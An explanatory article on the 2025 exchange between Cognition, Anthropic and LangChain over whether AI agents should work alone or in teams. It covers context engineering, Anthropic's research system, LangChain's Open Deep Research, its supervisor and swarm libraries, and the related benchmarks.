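# LangChain and the 2025 debate over multi-agent systems

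## What Cognition and Anthropic argued in June 2025

LangChain is an American company that makes software for building applications with language models. Developers use its open-source framework, LangGraph, to define an AI agent's steps, their order and the information passed between them. They use its platform, LangSmith, to inspect and test the agent. In June 2025, LangChain took part in a brief public exchange about whether developers should give a job to one agent or divide it among several. The other participants were Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models and products that run on them.

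An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and uses the results to decide its next step. The tools might search the web, open a file or run a program. In a multi-agent system, several agents, each with its own instructions and context, work on one task or serve one user.

The exchange took less than a week. On 10 June LangChain released *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, in which Fu-Hinthorn (2025) compared a single agent with two multi-agent designs and predicted that multi-agent systems would become more common. Walden Yan, Cognition's co-founder and chief product officer, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* on 12 June. Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system* on 13 June, according to its index of engineering posts. A newsletter item listed in Pulse Augur's *Cognition and Anthropic debate multi-agent AI development approaches* places the two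 posts within the same 24 hours. On 16 June Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive, replied to both posts in *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, arguing that they had a lot in common despite their titles (Chase, 2025).

Much of the argument depends on the context window, a limit that every language model has. Models read and write text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. The window holds a fixed number of tokens, and everything the model takes into account in one call has to fit in it, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Anthropic's system in June 2025 had a window of 200,000 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Subagents* that the largest windows generally held about 1,000,000 by 2026, but that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. An agent that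 works for hours fills its window with old search results and abandoned attempts, and the quality of its work can drop well before the window is full.

Context engineering means automatically deciding, at each step, what information goes into the model's context window. Chase credits Cognition's post with introducing the term as a successor to "prompt engineering", which means wording an instruction well. Yan called context engineering "effectively the #1 job of engineers building AI agents". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) used the term three months later.

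A subagent, which is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent and returns a result to it, can relieve a crowded context window. The subagent starts with an empty window, so its false starts and intermediate reading never reach the agent that called it. The drawback is that it has only the information the calling agent passes on. Cognition and Anthropic both recognized the benefit and the drawback but weighed them differently, in part because they were building different things.

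### Cognition's case against dividing the work

Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Yan founded Cognition in November 2023, according to Contrary Research. Its product, Devin, carries out whole software tasks, from planning the change to writing the code and checking that it works. The parts of a program have to fit together exactly, and Yan's writing reflects that requirement throughout.

Yan's post opened with the line "Frameworks for LLM Agents have been surprisingly disappointing", which Kellogg (2025) quoted on the social network Bluesky a few days later in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*. Yan compared the state of the field with the early web, when developers had raw HTML and no settled way of building with it. React, which Facebook released in 2013, came to dominate web development because it gave developers a philosophy of how to build as well as a scaffold for their code. Agents had nothing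 comparable yet. Yan also thought some libraries were spreading a bad philosophy, and named OpenAI's Swarm and Microsoft's AutoGen, which both help developers assemble groups of cooperating agents. Yan considered this "the wrong way of building agents", a phrase that Cosine, a competing maker of coding agents, disputed in *You Should Build Multi-Agents*. The criticism also applied to LangChain, which offered add-ons to LangGraph for the same purpose.

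Yan argued against a design in which a main agent splits a task into parts, subagents work on the parts at the same time, and a final agent combines the results. His example was a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player taps the screen to steer a bird through gaps between pipes. The main agent asks one subagent to build a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes, the invisible regions that register a collision, and another to build a bird that the player can move up and down. The first subagent misreads its instruction and produces a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that does not look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The final agent then has to combine two parts that were each built on a misunderstanding.

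Yan gave two reasons why the obvious fix, copying the original Flappy Bird task to both subagents, does not solve the problem.

In a real product, the user and the main agent have usually exchanged several messages, and the main agent has opened files and called tools, before it divides the work. Any detail from that history may change what a subtask means. For example, if the user asked four messages earlier for the game to run on a small square screen, a subagent told only to "build a Flappy Bird clone" would not know about that requirement. Yan concluded from this that agents should share context, and should share full agent traces (complete records of what an agent read, did and got back) rather than individual messages. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, the blogger jxnl (2025), who hosted a session with Yan that September, compares the alternative to a game of telephone,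 in which information is lost each time one agent paraphrases for the next.

The other reason applies even when both subagents receive the full trace up to the split, because they still cannot see each other's work while they do it. One may draw the bird in chunky pixels while the other paints a smooth, shaded background. Both choices are fair readings of the request, since nothing in the trace specifies a style. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, describes this as failing "in a quieter way", which seems right because the result is unusable even though no subagent has misunderstood anything. Yan's principle was that "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results."

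The risk of conflicting decisions is the main objection to the parallel design. A developer can provide full traces by copying more text, which uses more tokens, but copying text at the start cannot prevent conflicts between decisions the agents have not made yet. Code involves many such decisions because almost every line settles something, such as a name, a unit or a file format, that other lines will rely on. Yan thought the two principles were so rarely worth breaking that developers should rule out any design that breaks them by default.

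Yan instead recommended a single-threaded agent that does the subtasks in sequence and keeps its whole history in context. When it draws the bird, the background is already in its context. This is slower because nothing runs in parallel, and on very large tasks the history eventually overflows the context window. For those tasks, Yan proposed adding a separate model, used only to compress the history of actions and conversation into the key details, events and decisions. Yan admitted that this is hard to get right because it requires working out which details will matter later. Cognition had trained a smaller model for this purpose.

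Kellogg objected that adding a compression model alongside the main one already makes a multi-agent system. Under the definition above, it does not, because a model that summarises text when called has no tools and does not choose the next step. The objection still has some merit. A summary of a long history loses information just as a summary for a subagent does, so Yan's remedy does not fully avoid that loss. It does keep a single decision-maker, so even if the summary omits why the agent chose pixel art, no second agent is choosing watercolour at the same time.

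Yan supported the argument with cases from existing coding tools. In June 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started subagents but did not work in parallel with them, and it generally used them to answer questions rather than to write code. Yan saw this as a deliberately simple design that followed the principles. Yan also cited an approach that had failed for Cognition. In 2024 many coding tools, including Cognition's Devin, had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file, because large models were bad at producing correctly formatted edits. The small model would make mistakes when the description was even slightly ambiguous. By 2025 developers more often had one model both decide on the edit and make it.

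Yan considered whether agents could talk to each other to resolve conflicting changes, as engineers do, but thought that agents in 2025 could not yet hold that kind of long, proactive discussion much more reliably than a single agent could do the work alone. The post therefore said that collaboration between agents produced "fragile systems", a phrase that the developer guide *Cognition / Devin* repeats in its summary. Yan expected the ability to emerge largely on its own as single agents got better at communicating with people, so the advice was provisional. In 2026, Cognition announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now included a few multi-agent flows.

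Cognition's post contains no measurements, and its illustrations are, as Chase called them, "toy examples". They were backed by Cognition's experience of running a commercial coding agent, which is some evidence, but outsiders could not check it. Anthropic did publish numbers, but they were about a different kind of work.

### Anthropic's case for dividing the search

Anthropic had added a feature called Research to its Claude assistant earlier in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places*, Claude runs multiple searches across the web and the user's own work documents. This kind of research calls for an agent because each finding changes what is worth looking for next, so nobody can write out the steps beforehand. Anthropic argued for using several agents because of the volume of material. It described the essence of search as compression, or distilling a little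 insight from a great deal of text, and gave each subagent a share of the text to distil.

When the system receives a question, a lead agent analyses it, plans an approach and saves the plan to external memory. The system truncates the lead agent's context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens, and without the plan the agent could not judge what remains to be done. The lead agent then creates subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each a specific research task. Each subagent searches independently in its own context window, assesses the results, looks for gaps and refines its next query, then sends back only its findings. The lead agent synthesises these and, if it needs more, creates further subagents or changes its strategy. When it has enough, the system passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to match claims to the passages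 that support them. The user then receives the cited report.

Anthropic openly described the failures of its early versions, which started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for nonexistent sources and let agents distract one another with constant updates. Short instructions caused much of the trouble. When the lead agent told its subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage", one explored the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. As in the Flappy Bird example, the instructions were vague and the subagents could not see one another's work.

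Unlike Yan, Anthropic's remedy was to instruct the lead agent to write better briefs, each with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Yan demanded that subagents see the lead agent's full trace, but Anthropic accepted a design in which they do not. Its instructions also told the lead agent how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might get two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than ten subagents with clearly separate responsibilities.

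The best-known figure in the post comes from Anthropic's internal evaluation of research tasks, in which a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic illustrated the difference with a request for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This task suits a team unusually well because no company's board depends on any other's. Anthropic said the advantage was greatest on such "breadth-first" questions, which have many independent directions to pursue at once. It did not publish the evaluation's questions or the two underlying scores, so readers can conclude that the gain was large on the tasks Anthropic chose but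 can infer little about its size elsewhere.

Anthropic explained the gain using results from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information on the web. Three factors accounted for 95% of the variance in performance: the number of tokens used, the number of tool calls, and the choice of model. Token use alone accounted for 80%. Anthropic concluded that a team of agents succeeds mainly because it can use enough tokens to answer the question.

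Anthropic's argument attributes the gains to the amount of reading and reasoning the system does, and treats dividing the work among agents as a way to do more of it than one context window can hold. This reasoning is persuasive for questions that need more than one window, but neither figure shows that a team would beat a single agent with the same token budget on a question that fits in one, because the 90.2% comparison did not hold token use equal. Performance also depends on the model, as Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

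In Anthropic's data, an agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems make commercial sense only when the answer is worth a lot to the user. Users gain speed as well as quality, since running subagents in parallel and letting each use several tools at once cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

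The post persuaded Willison, who had seen little reason to run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt would usually do. On 14 June he wrote, "OK, I'm sold on multi-agent LLM systems now."

Anthropic itself set limits on the method, close to those Yan would have set. It advised against using the multi-agent systems available at the time for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and gave programming as an example. It wrote that most coding tasks "involve fewer truly parallelizable tasks than research" and that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents in real time". Chase quoted the passage at length three days later.

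## LangChain's answer: share the reading, keep the writing together

In his reply of 16 June, Chase argued that Cognition and Anthropic had faced the same difficulty of getting each agent the information it needs for its part of the work. He wrote that even the smartest person cannot do a job well without knowing its context, and that the same held for the models of 2025. Chase found this concern in several places in Anthropic's post, although the post did not use the term "context engineering". Anthropic's agents summarised each finished phase of work and stored the essentials outside the context window, and an agent nearing its context limit could start fresh subagents and hand them the work.

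Chase argued that the companies gave opposite advice about whether to use one agent or several because they were doing different kinds of work. In his terms, an agent reads when it gathers information and writes when it produces something whose parts have to fit together, such as code or a report. Coding and research involve both, in different proportions. He argued that multi-agent systems that mainly read are easier to manage than those that mainly write.

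Chase reasoned in part that agents can read in parallel more easily than they can write. Agents that write in parallel have to share context, and the system then has to merge their output into a coherent whole. Chase also quoted Yan's principle about conflicting decisions. He granted that it applies to reading too, but thought that conflicting writes typically have far worse results.

Chase's reason was that agents writing at the same time can produce conflicting work that is hard to reconcile. One of his examples suggests why conflicts in reading are easier to repair. Anthropic's subagents duplicated one another's searches on the semiconductor shortage and missed other parts of the topic. A lead agent can recover from that by discarding the duplicates and ordering another search. If two subagents bring back different figures, it can check them or report the disagreement. But an agent that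 receives a pixelated bird and a smoothly painted background has to have one of them remade. This advantage of reading shrinks when nobody notices the gap, since a report that leaves out half the topic can still look finished. Chase used the semiconductor example only to show that even a system that mostly reads needs careful briefs.

Chase's main evidence was the design of Anthropic's Research feature, in which subagents search in parallel but a single main agent writes the report in one call. He took this to mean that Anthropic saw writing by several agents as needlessly complex. That is probably his own inference, since he quoted Anthropic at length on other matters but not on this one. The separate citation agent does not contradict the single-writer rule, because it starts only after the main agent has finished. Still, one company's design choice is weak evidence that the alternative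 does worse, and Chase reported no test of a version with several writers.

If the rule is right, the two posts mostly describe different tasks. Yan warned against parallel agents for work that is mostly writing, while Anthropic recommended them for work that is mostly reading. Chase concluded that no single design suits every problem and that developers should try several.

### Whether dependence is the better test

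The obvious objection is that a task's suitability for multiple agents depends on how much its parts depend on one another, and that the split between reading and writing is only a rough guide to this. For example, 50 agents could write one-page profiles of 50 companies at once, in separate files and a fixed format, because no profile constrains any other. But if a user wants to know who ultimately owns one company through a chain of holding companies, a second agent would have nothing to do, even though the task is pure reading, because an agent has to learn the name of each owner before it can search for the next.

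Floyd makes a friendly version of the objection, calling the distinction between reading and writing the fastest proxy for whether one piece of work makes a choice that the others depend on. Floyd compares it with an old database rule that lets many programs read a record at once but gives a program sole access while it changes the record. The comparison helps up to a point. A database lock protects a single record, but the bird and the background in Yan's example could sit in separate files and still clash, because the conflict is between two decisions about style. Floyd also points out that agents that only read can collide when a task is so vague that each has to decide what it means, which describes the semiconductor case well.

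Research subagents also write, since each returns a report of its findings. Chase's categories leave unclear why these reports seldom cause the trouble that parallel code does. Dependence explains the difference, because the lead agent can reword, combine or discard the reports. A subagent's text becomes risky when it goes into the finished product largely unchanged.

Chase's wording allows for much of this. He wrote that reading systems "tend to be more manageable", noted that coding and research each involve both reading and writing, and ended with Anthropic's warning against multi-agent systems for work with "many dependencies between agents". But he did not make dependence the rule, and a developer who followed his heading alone would get both the company profiles and the ownership search wrong. Dependence is the more accurate test, though developers often cannot see the dependencies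 until the work is under way, while they can usually tell at the start whether an agent will only be looking things up. Chase's version is therefore a reasonable default when nobody has yet worked out how the parts relate.

### LangChain's commercial interest

Chase spent much of the post matching the problems in Anthropic's account of running agents in production to LangChain's paid and free products. Agents run for a long time, so after an error they need to resume where they stopped rather than start over, which LangGraph allows. They also behave differently from one run to the next even with identical instructions, so developers need a record of each step, which LangSmith keeps. LangSmith also helps with evaluation. Chase endorsed Anthropic's advice to start with about 20 test cases, have a model do the scoring and keep some human testing.

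Chase also made a technical argument for LangGraph, that developers can do context engineering only if they fully control what reaches the model and which steps run in what order, because earlier steps produce the material that later ones see. He called LangGraph a low-level framework with "no hidden prompts" and no prescribed design. This was a fair answer to Yan's complaint about frameworks that push developers towards teams of agents, but Chase left out LangChain's own add-ons for building such teams, the supervisor and swarm libraries.

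The conclusion that the right design depends on the task suits LangChain, whose framework supports all the designs. That does not make it wrong, and both Yan and Anthropic had limited their advice in similar ways. The claim that LangGraph is the remedy deserves less weight, because Chase did not compare it with other frameworks or with agents written in plain code.

LangChain itself moved beyond low-level tools. In a later interview, published as Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase said that context engineering described everything LangChain had done before the term existed. He called Deep Agents, a newer LangChain product built on LangGraph with a planning tool and a method for compressing long histories, "very opinionated". Chase dated the change of direction to about June and July 2025, the weeks of this exchange, when LangChain noticed that several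 successful agents all ran a model in a simple loop and differed mainly in how they managed context. Structure that developers used to build in LangGraph was moving into written instructions and tools.

Passing work between agents was still awkward. A Deep Agents subagent returns only its final message, and LangChain saw subagents do a lot of work, then end by referring the main agent to the work above, which it could not see. To fix this, LangChain told subagents explicitly that their final message had to contain the answer.

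### Open Deep Research as a test of the rule

LangChain had its own evidence, which Chase did not mention. It had been building a research agent, Open Deep Research, whose repository dates from 20 November 2024 according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The agent went through three designs, and Lance Martin, who built the original one, later wrote about them.

Martin had found agents frustrating in 2023, when models called tools unreliably and had small context windows, so in late 2024 he released a fixed workflow, in which ordinary code sets the steps and the model fills in each one. A model call turned the user's request into a list of sections, workers researched and wrote them in parallel, and the program joined the results. The workflow was fast, but it split every request into sections whether or not that suited the question. It also avoided tool calling, which became a handicap as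 models got better at calling tools. The reports were sometimes disjointed because the workers wrote without seeing one another's sections.

Martin then moved to a multi-agent system that could call tools and plan its own research, but each subagent still wrote its own section, and the reports were still disjointed. LangChain used this design until shortly before Chase's post. In a copy of the repository from 2 June 2025, the *open deep research* documentation describes independent agents working in parallel, each "responsible for researching and writing a specific section". It recommends this version for speed and the older workflow when quality and accuracy are critical. It also describes the older workflow as creating sections one by one, whereas Martin remembers parallel workers. The workflow may have changed, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

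The third design kept the parallel research and moved all the writing to the end. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025), published on 16 July, describes a system that first asks the user for any missing details and condenses the conversation into a research brief. A supervisor, the agent that delegates the work, decides whether the brief divides into independent topics and gives each topic to a subagent with its own context window. When a subagent finishes searching, it makes one more model call to write up what it found with citations, leaving out failed searches and irrelevant pages. The supervisor can order more research if it sees gaps. A single model call then writes the whole report from the brief and the findings. LangChain acknowledged that it had run into the coordination problem Cognition described.

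LangChain kept several agents for research to handle requests such as comparing how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety. Its single-agent version searched for all three companies at once and got the results back as one long string. It then sent another round of queries, on topics such as OpenAI's work on reward modelling and DeepMind's on political philosophy. At each step the model had to process material about all three companies, although OpenAI's reward models are irrelevant to choosing the next search about DeepMind. LangChain also observed that a single agent with several topics ran fewer searches on each before it stopped. With a separate subagent for each company, each one processed only the material about its own company. The comparison needed all three sets of findings, so it was made in the final writing call.

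This history fits Chase's rule closely, and it is more credible because LangChain tried the design it now advises against and gave it up. But LangChain published no controlled comparison, and the July post refers to "our experiments" and "our own evals" without giving figures. Martin changed the approach to tools and planning as well as the division of labour, and models were improving throughout. The strongest evidence is that the reports stayed disjointed when everything except the parallel writing had changed, which points to the parallel writing as the cause.

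Other teams have since kept parallel writing and added ways to coordinate it. In *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, Meituan's LongCat team (2026) had several planning agents agree on a detailed specification of the report before writing began. Each research agent then received the whole specification and researched and wrote one section without seeing the others. A global editor checked the assembled draft for repetition and conflicts and told local editors what to change. In *CogGen* (2026), parallel writers follow a common outline and a reviewer checks the whole draft. In *SearchArt* (2026), one agent unifies the style of chapters written in parallel. These designs settle shared decisions beforehand or repair conflicts later, which supports the view that dependence is the real obstacle. Parallel writing also creates extra work, since LongCat's editors have to read the full draft repeatedly.

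LangChain has a single writer produce the whole report in one call. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single writer, but has it write one section at a time because the researchers found that reports written in one go tend to read like lists of facts. The writer consults a store of notes and archived web pages as it works.

### Scores and later development

Martin reported that the third version scored 43.5 on DeepResearch Bench in July 2025, which put it in the top ten. The benchmark has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, and a language model marks each report alongside a reference report (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The score is the report's share of the two reports' combined marks, so 50 would mean that it matched the reference, and 43.5 means that it earned roughly 77% as many marks as the reference. *DeepResearch Bench* advises readers to look at rankings and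 proportional differences, because this scoring method bunches the best systems together.

A place in the top ten shows that the design was competitive for a small open-source project. It doesn't show that moving the writing to the end improved the reports, because neither Martin nor LangChain published a score for the earlier versions. *O-Researcher* (2026) comes closer to this comparison. It found that GPT-5 scored 42.92 without a parallel workflow and 49.60 with one, with large gains in both comprehensiveness and insight. That is good evidence for dividing research, but the test changed the whole workflow at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from isolated contexts and how much from more searching.

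Open Deep Research scored higher with newer models. Zhu and colleagues list it at 50.60 with GPT-5, against 52.76 for their own system with the same model. The gap in citation accuracy was much wider, at 34.74% for LangChain's reports and 60.04% for theirs. This may be because LangChain's writer works from condensed findings while theirs can go back to the archived pages, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation. By April 2026 the best score on the benchmark had reached 57.00. Its maintainers were then about to replace the judge model, so later results, such as the LongCat team's 55.25 with a different judge, are not comparable with these scores.

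Researchers still use the agent for comparison. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a November benchmark of professional research tasks, tested Open Deep Research with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on a sample of 24 cases. It scored 57.11, ahead of OpenAI's o3 Deep Research at 52.15. The same DeepSeek model scored 11.67 points lower in the benchmark's own research framework, so the way LangChain organised the work made a considerable difference, though it is unclear from this result which part was responsible.

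LangChain seems to have moved on from Open Deep Research. The last ten changes that RepoPilot's *langchain-ai/open_deep_research* (2026) listed in May were all automatic updates to software the project depends on. The company now teaches developers to build a research agent on Deep Agents, and its instructions are more cautious about parallel work than the 2025 instructions were. In LangChain's *Build a deep research agent*, as it stood in November 2026, the main agent starts with one subagent for most questions, on the grounds that one broad search uses fewer tokens than several narrow ones. It may run up to three in parallel only for explicit comparisons or clearly independent aspects of a question, and the guide's leading example is again the comparison of the three AI companies. The main agent still writes the report alone.

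## How the supervisor and swarm libraries work, and how they performed

In early 2025, LangChain released langgraph-supervisor and langgraph-swarm, the two add-ons that Chase left out of his reply. Both let a developer combine several agents, such as one for refunds and one for technical problems, into a single assistant. In a supervisor system, only the supervisor talks to the user, and it delegates work to subagents. In a swarm, the active agent talks to the user directly until it passes control to another.

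Both libraries pass control through a handoff, which is a tool with a short description and a name such as "transfer_to_math_expert". When the model calls the tool, LangGraph starts the named agent. The model chooses which agent to start based on little more than the names and descriptions, so LangChain tells developers in its *Subagents* guide to choose them carefully.

### Buying coffee with each library

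LangChain's *Multi-agent*, the overview page in its current documentation, compares the designs through an example in which a user asks an assistant to buy coffee. One agent specialises in coffee and has a tool that places the order. The page uses the newer names "subagents" and "handoffs", but control moves as it does in the two libraries. Using a tool takes two model calls, one to request it and another to respond to the result, because the model receives the result only in its next call.

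| Model call | Supervisor, every request | Swarm, first request | Swarm, repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisor delegates to the coffee agent | First agent hands off to the coffee agent | Coffee agent places the order |
| 2 | Coffee agent places the order | Coffee agent places the order | Coffee agent answers the user |
| 3 | Coffee agent reports to the supervisor | Coffee agent answers the user | |
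| 4 | Supervisor answers the user | | |

The supervisor system needs 4 calls and the swarm needs 3, because the swarm's coffee agent can tell the user directly that the order has gone through. If the user then asks to "buy coffee again", the supervisor system repeats all 4 calls, for a total of 8. The swarm's coffee agent is still active, so the swarm skips the handoff and needs only 2 more calls, for a total of 5.

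These counts assume that every agent picks the right tool and needs no more information from the user. The swarm's saving on the second request also depends on the user needing the same agent again. If the user asked for a train ticket instead, the coffee agent would hand off to a travel agent, and the swarm would need 3 calls again. The developer also has to add a component that saves the conversation between messages. According to PyPI's *LangGraph Multi-Agent Swarm*, the library's page on the public index of Python software, a swarm without this component loses the conversation history and the record of which agent was last active.

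The supervisor design does better when a request spans several subjects. In LangChain's example, a user asks for a comparison of Python, JavaScript and Rust for web development, and each language has its own agent with about 2,000 tokens of documentation. A supervisor can call all three subagents at once and combine their answers, which takes 5 calls and about 9,000 tokens. The handoff design takes at least 7 calls and 14,000 tokens, because only one agent can be active at a time and the conversation grows as it passes from one to the next.

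However, LangChain's reference page for its supervisor library, *langgraph-supervisor*, lists parallel tool calls as off by default. Unless the developer changes that setting, the supervisor would consult the three subagents in turn, making 4 calls of its own in addition to their 3. The total of 7 is the same as the minimum for handoffs.

### What each agent gets to see

Turning off parallel calls largely prevents two subagents from making incompatible choices at the same moment, a danger central to Yan's argument. The supervisor library also partly implements Yan's recommendation to share full traces. When the supervisor delegates, the subagent receives the supervisor's whole message history by default, according to PyPI's *LangGraph Multi-Agent Supervisor*. A subagent asked to build part of a game would therefore have the user's message about the small square screen, even if it was sent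 four messages earlier.

Much less comes back, because by default only the subagent's last message enters the shared history, without its searches, tool results or intermediate reasoning. LangChain's sample program for the library shows where this could cause trouble. The user asks for the combined headcount of five large technology companies. A research agent looks up the five figures, and the supervisor then passes the work to a maths agent, which adds them. The maths agent can do this only if the research agent lists the figures in its last message, rather than just saying that the research is complete.

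LangChain's *Subagents* guide describes this as a common failure. The developer can avoid it by writing clearer instructions, as LangChain did for Deep Agents, or by changing a setting to return the full history. The full history uses more tokens, but it lets later subagents see decisions that an earlier one made and did not report, such as a choice of pixel art.

A swarm keeps more of the trace. All its agents add to one shared list of messages, and a handoff passes on the whole list and a note that the transfer succeeded. The default swarm is close to the single-threaded agent that Yan recommended, because it has one continuous history and only one agent is active at a time. The main difference is that the instructions and tools change with each handoff.

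The drawback of the shared list is that each agent has to process everything the others did, relevant or not. LangChain no longer thinks this is worthwhile. Its newer guide, *Handoffs*, builds the pattern without the swarm library, and the outgoing agent passes on only its transfer request and an acknowledgement. LangChain explains that "irrelevant internal reasoning" may confuse the next agent and that the extra text uses tokens. If the next agent needs more, LangChain suggests adding a summary to the acknowledgement. That brings back the paraphrasing Yan wanted to avoid, and LangChain offers no measurements showing that it works better than passing on the full history.

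For most uses, though, LangChain now recommends a single agent whose instructions and tools change during the conversation. When a customer reports a broken phone, for example, the agent starts with instructions to ask about the warranty and a tool to record the answer. Once it has used that tool, the program gives it new instructions and tools for identifying the fault, then another set for offering a repair or passing the case to a person. The agent has only a few tools to choose from at each stage, but one agent handles every stage. This is a good way to get the main benefit of a swarm when one team controls all the instructions, and Yan would have little reason to object to it.

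### Why LangChain tested the designs

LangChain's interest in multi-agent designs came partly from testing how much a single agent could handle. LangChain's *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (February 2025) tested the company's email assistant, which schedules meetings and answers customers' questions. The company wrote 30 tasks for each job and ran every task three times. To pass, the agent had to call the expected tools in the expected order and send an email that passed evaluation by a second model. LangChain then gave the agent instructions and tools for a growing number of unrelated jobs, such as human resources and legal compliance, and measured how its performance on the original tasks declined.

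Performance generally fell as the irrelevant material grew, and fell faster on tasks that needed more tool calls. Agents often failed to follow unusual instructions, such as a rule against taking a certain action for customers in the European Union. But the models differed greatly. OpenAI's gpt-4o passed only 2% of the scheduling runs once the agent had seven domains, LangChain's term for jobs with their own instructions and tools. OpenAI's o1 passed 71% with the scheduling domain alone and stayed roughly stable as LangChain added others. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also held up fairly well. LangChain ended by asking whether a multi-agent design, such as a supervisor, would do better than a single agent with many domains.

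Fu-Hinthorn took up that question in the June 2025 benchmark, using different tasks. These were the first 100 retail tasks in the test set of τ-bench, which tests agents in realistic settings such as retail customer support and flight booking. Fu-Hinthorn also created six other domains as distractions: home improvement, technical support, pharmacy, automotive, restaurants and Spotify playlists. Each had 19 tools and a set of written instructions, none of which helped with the retail tasks. With all six added, an agent responsible for every domain had 114 tools it didn't need.

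The single agent received all the tools and instructions, while the supervisor and swarm systems divided them among specialised agents. All three used gpt-4o.

### What the June benchmark found

The single agent scored slightly higher than the supervisor and the swarm with one irrelevant domain, but its score dropped sharply with two or more. The swarm scored slightly higher than the supervisor throughout.

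The single agent also used more tokens with every domain that Fu-Hinthorn added, because it had to process every domain's instructions and tool descriptions each time it called the model. Token use stayed flat for the swarm and the supervisor, where the retail agent's context stays about the same size however many other agents there are. The supervisor always used more tokens than the swarm, because it had to compose a reply after the subagent had already written one.

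That second reply also explains most of the supervisor's lower score. Fu-Hinthorn compared the problem to the game of telephone. Suppose the retail agent needs the customer to confirm an order number and a refund method, but the supervisor asks only about the order number. The customer confirms only that, so the retail agent still cannot issue the refund. In a swarm, the retail agent would have asked the customer directly.

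Fu-Hinthorn had raised the supervisor's score by nearly 50% through several changes. One was a tool that forwards a subagent's reply to the user word for word. The supervisor still has to decide to use the tool, so buying coffee would still take 4 model calls, but the last call no longer has to reproduce the whole reply and cannot distort it. This makes the supervisor more like a swarm, whose advantage was that its agents reply to the user directly.

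Another change reduced clutter in what the subagent sees by removing the messages about the handoff itself. This is a small piece of evidence against Yan's recommendation to share everything, although the deleted messages concerned who should do the work, not how to do it. Fu-Hinthorn also tried different names for the handoff tools, such as "delegate to" instead of "transfer to". The post does not report how much each change contributed, so developers cannot tell whether all three are worth copying.

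LangChain included the changes in the library as options, so a developer who keeps the default settings does not get the improved supervisor. Handoff messages stay in the history, and the developer has to add the forwarding tool. A team that tried the library once and found it disappointing may have been using something closer to the version that performed badly.

### How far the results apply

The benchmark is good evidence that irrelevant tools and instructions can seriously impair a single agent running on gpt-4o. It is weaker evidence for multi-agent systems in general, partly because the post reports results only for that model. In LangChain's February test, gpt-4o had handled irrelevant material much worse than o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single agent built on one of those might have kept its lead beyond one irrelevant domain, or lost it more gradually. The post also does not mention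 repeated runs, gives the scores only in charts, and has the placeholder "XYZ" where the name of the score should be.

The tasks also tested only a small part of what people want from a multi-agent system. Each one needed a single subagent, so the system had to choose the retail agent and then not interfere with it. Fu-Hinthorn acknowledged this, calling it a test of "best-case performance", and listed tasks that need several subagents as future work. Because no subagent depended on another's findings or worked in parallel, the results have little bearing on Yan's warning about conflicting decisions or on Anthropic's claim that parallel searches produce better research.

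The comparison also left out a single agent that loads only the tools it needs, a simpler remedy if the agent struggles because it has 114 irrelevant tools. LangChain now recommends this approach in many cases, but the June benchmark gave its single agent everything at once. Some of the swarm and supervisor's advantage may come from hiding irrelevant material, which does not require more than one agent.

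LangChain does not appear to have published a rerun with newer models. The closest later work, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), instead tested how well models direct groups of agents, judging the process as well as accuracy, speed and cost. Current models differed substantially on all of these, which is another reason not to assume that the ranking LangChain obtained with gpt-4o holds for other models.

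### LangChain's current advice

LangChain has since dropped the supervisor library but kept the design. It first advised developers to build supervisors from ordinary tools in most cases, because this gives them more control over context. By November 2026, LangChain's *Migrate from langgraph-supervisor* described the library as "no longer actively maintained". LangChain's reference page for the swarm library, *langgraph-swarm*, has no such notice.

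In the replacement, the developer writes a short function for each subagent and gives it to the main agent as a tool. The main agent calls the tool with a written request, and the function runs the subagent on that request and returns its final message. The developer can edit the function to change what the subagent receives or what the main agent gets back, for example by adding the full conversation to the request or returning a summary of the subagent's work along with its answer.

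The library gave each subagent the supervisor's whole history and ran one subagent at a time. In its basic form, the replacement gives each subagent only the request, and the main agent may call several at once. This makes it closer to Anthropic's research system, where results depend on how well the lead agent writes its briefs, and further from what Yan recommended. Developers who switch from the library to the replacement without adjusting the functions may find that their subagents lack information they used to receive.

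The library let developers put supervisors in charge of other supervisors, so a request about a refund might pass through a general supervisor and a billing supervisor before reaching the refunds agent. LangChain now also suggests putting all the subagents under one supervisor when they work independently. That seems wise given the June results, since information can be lost in paraphrase at each extra layer.

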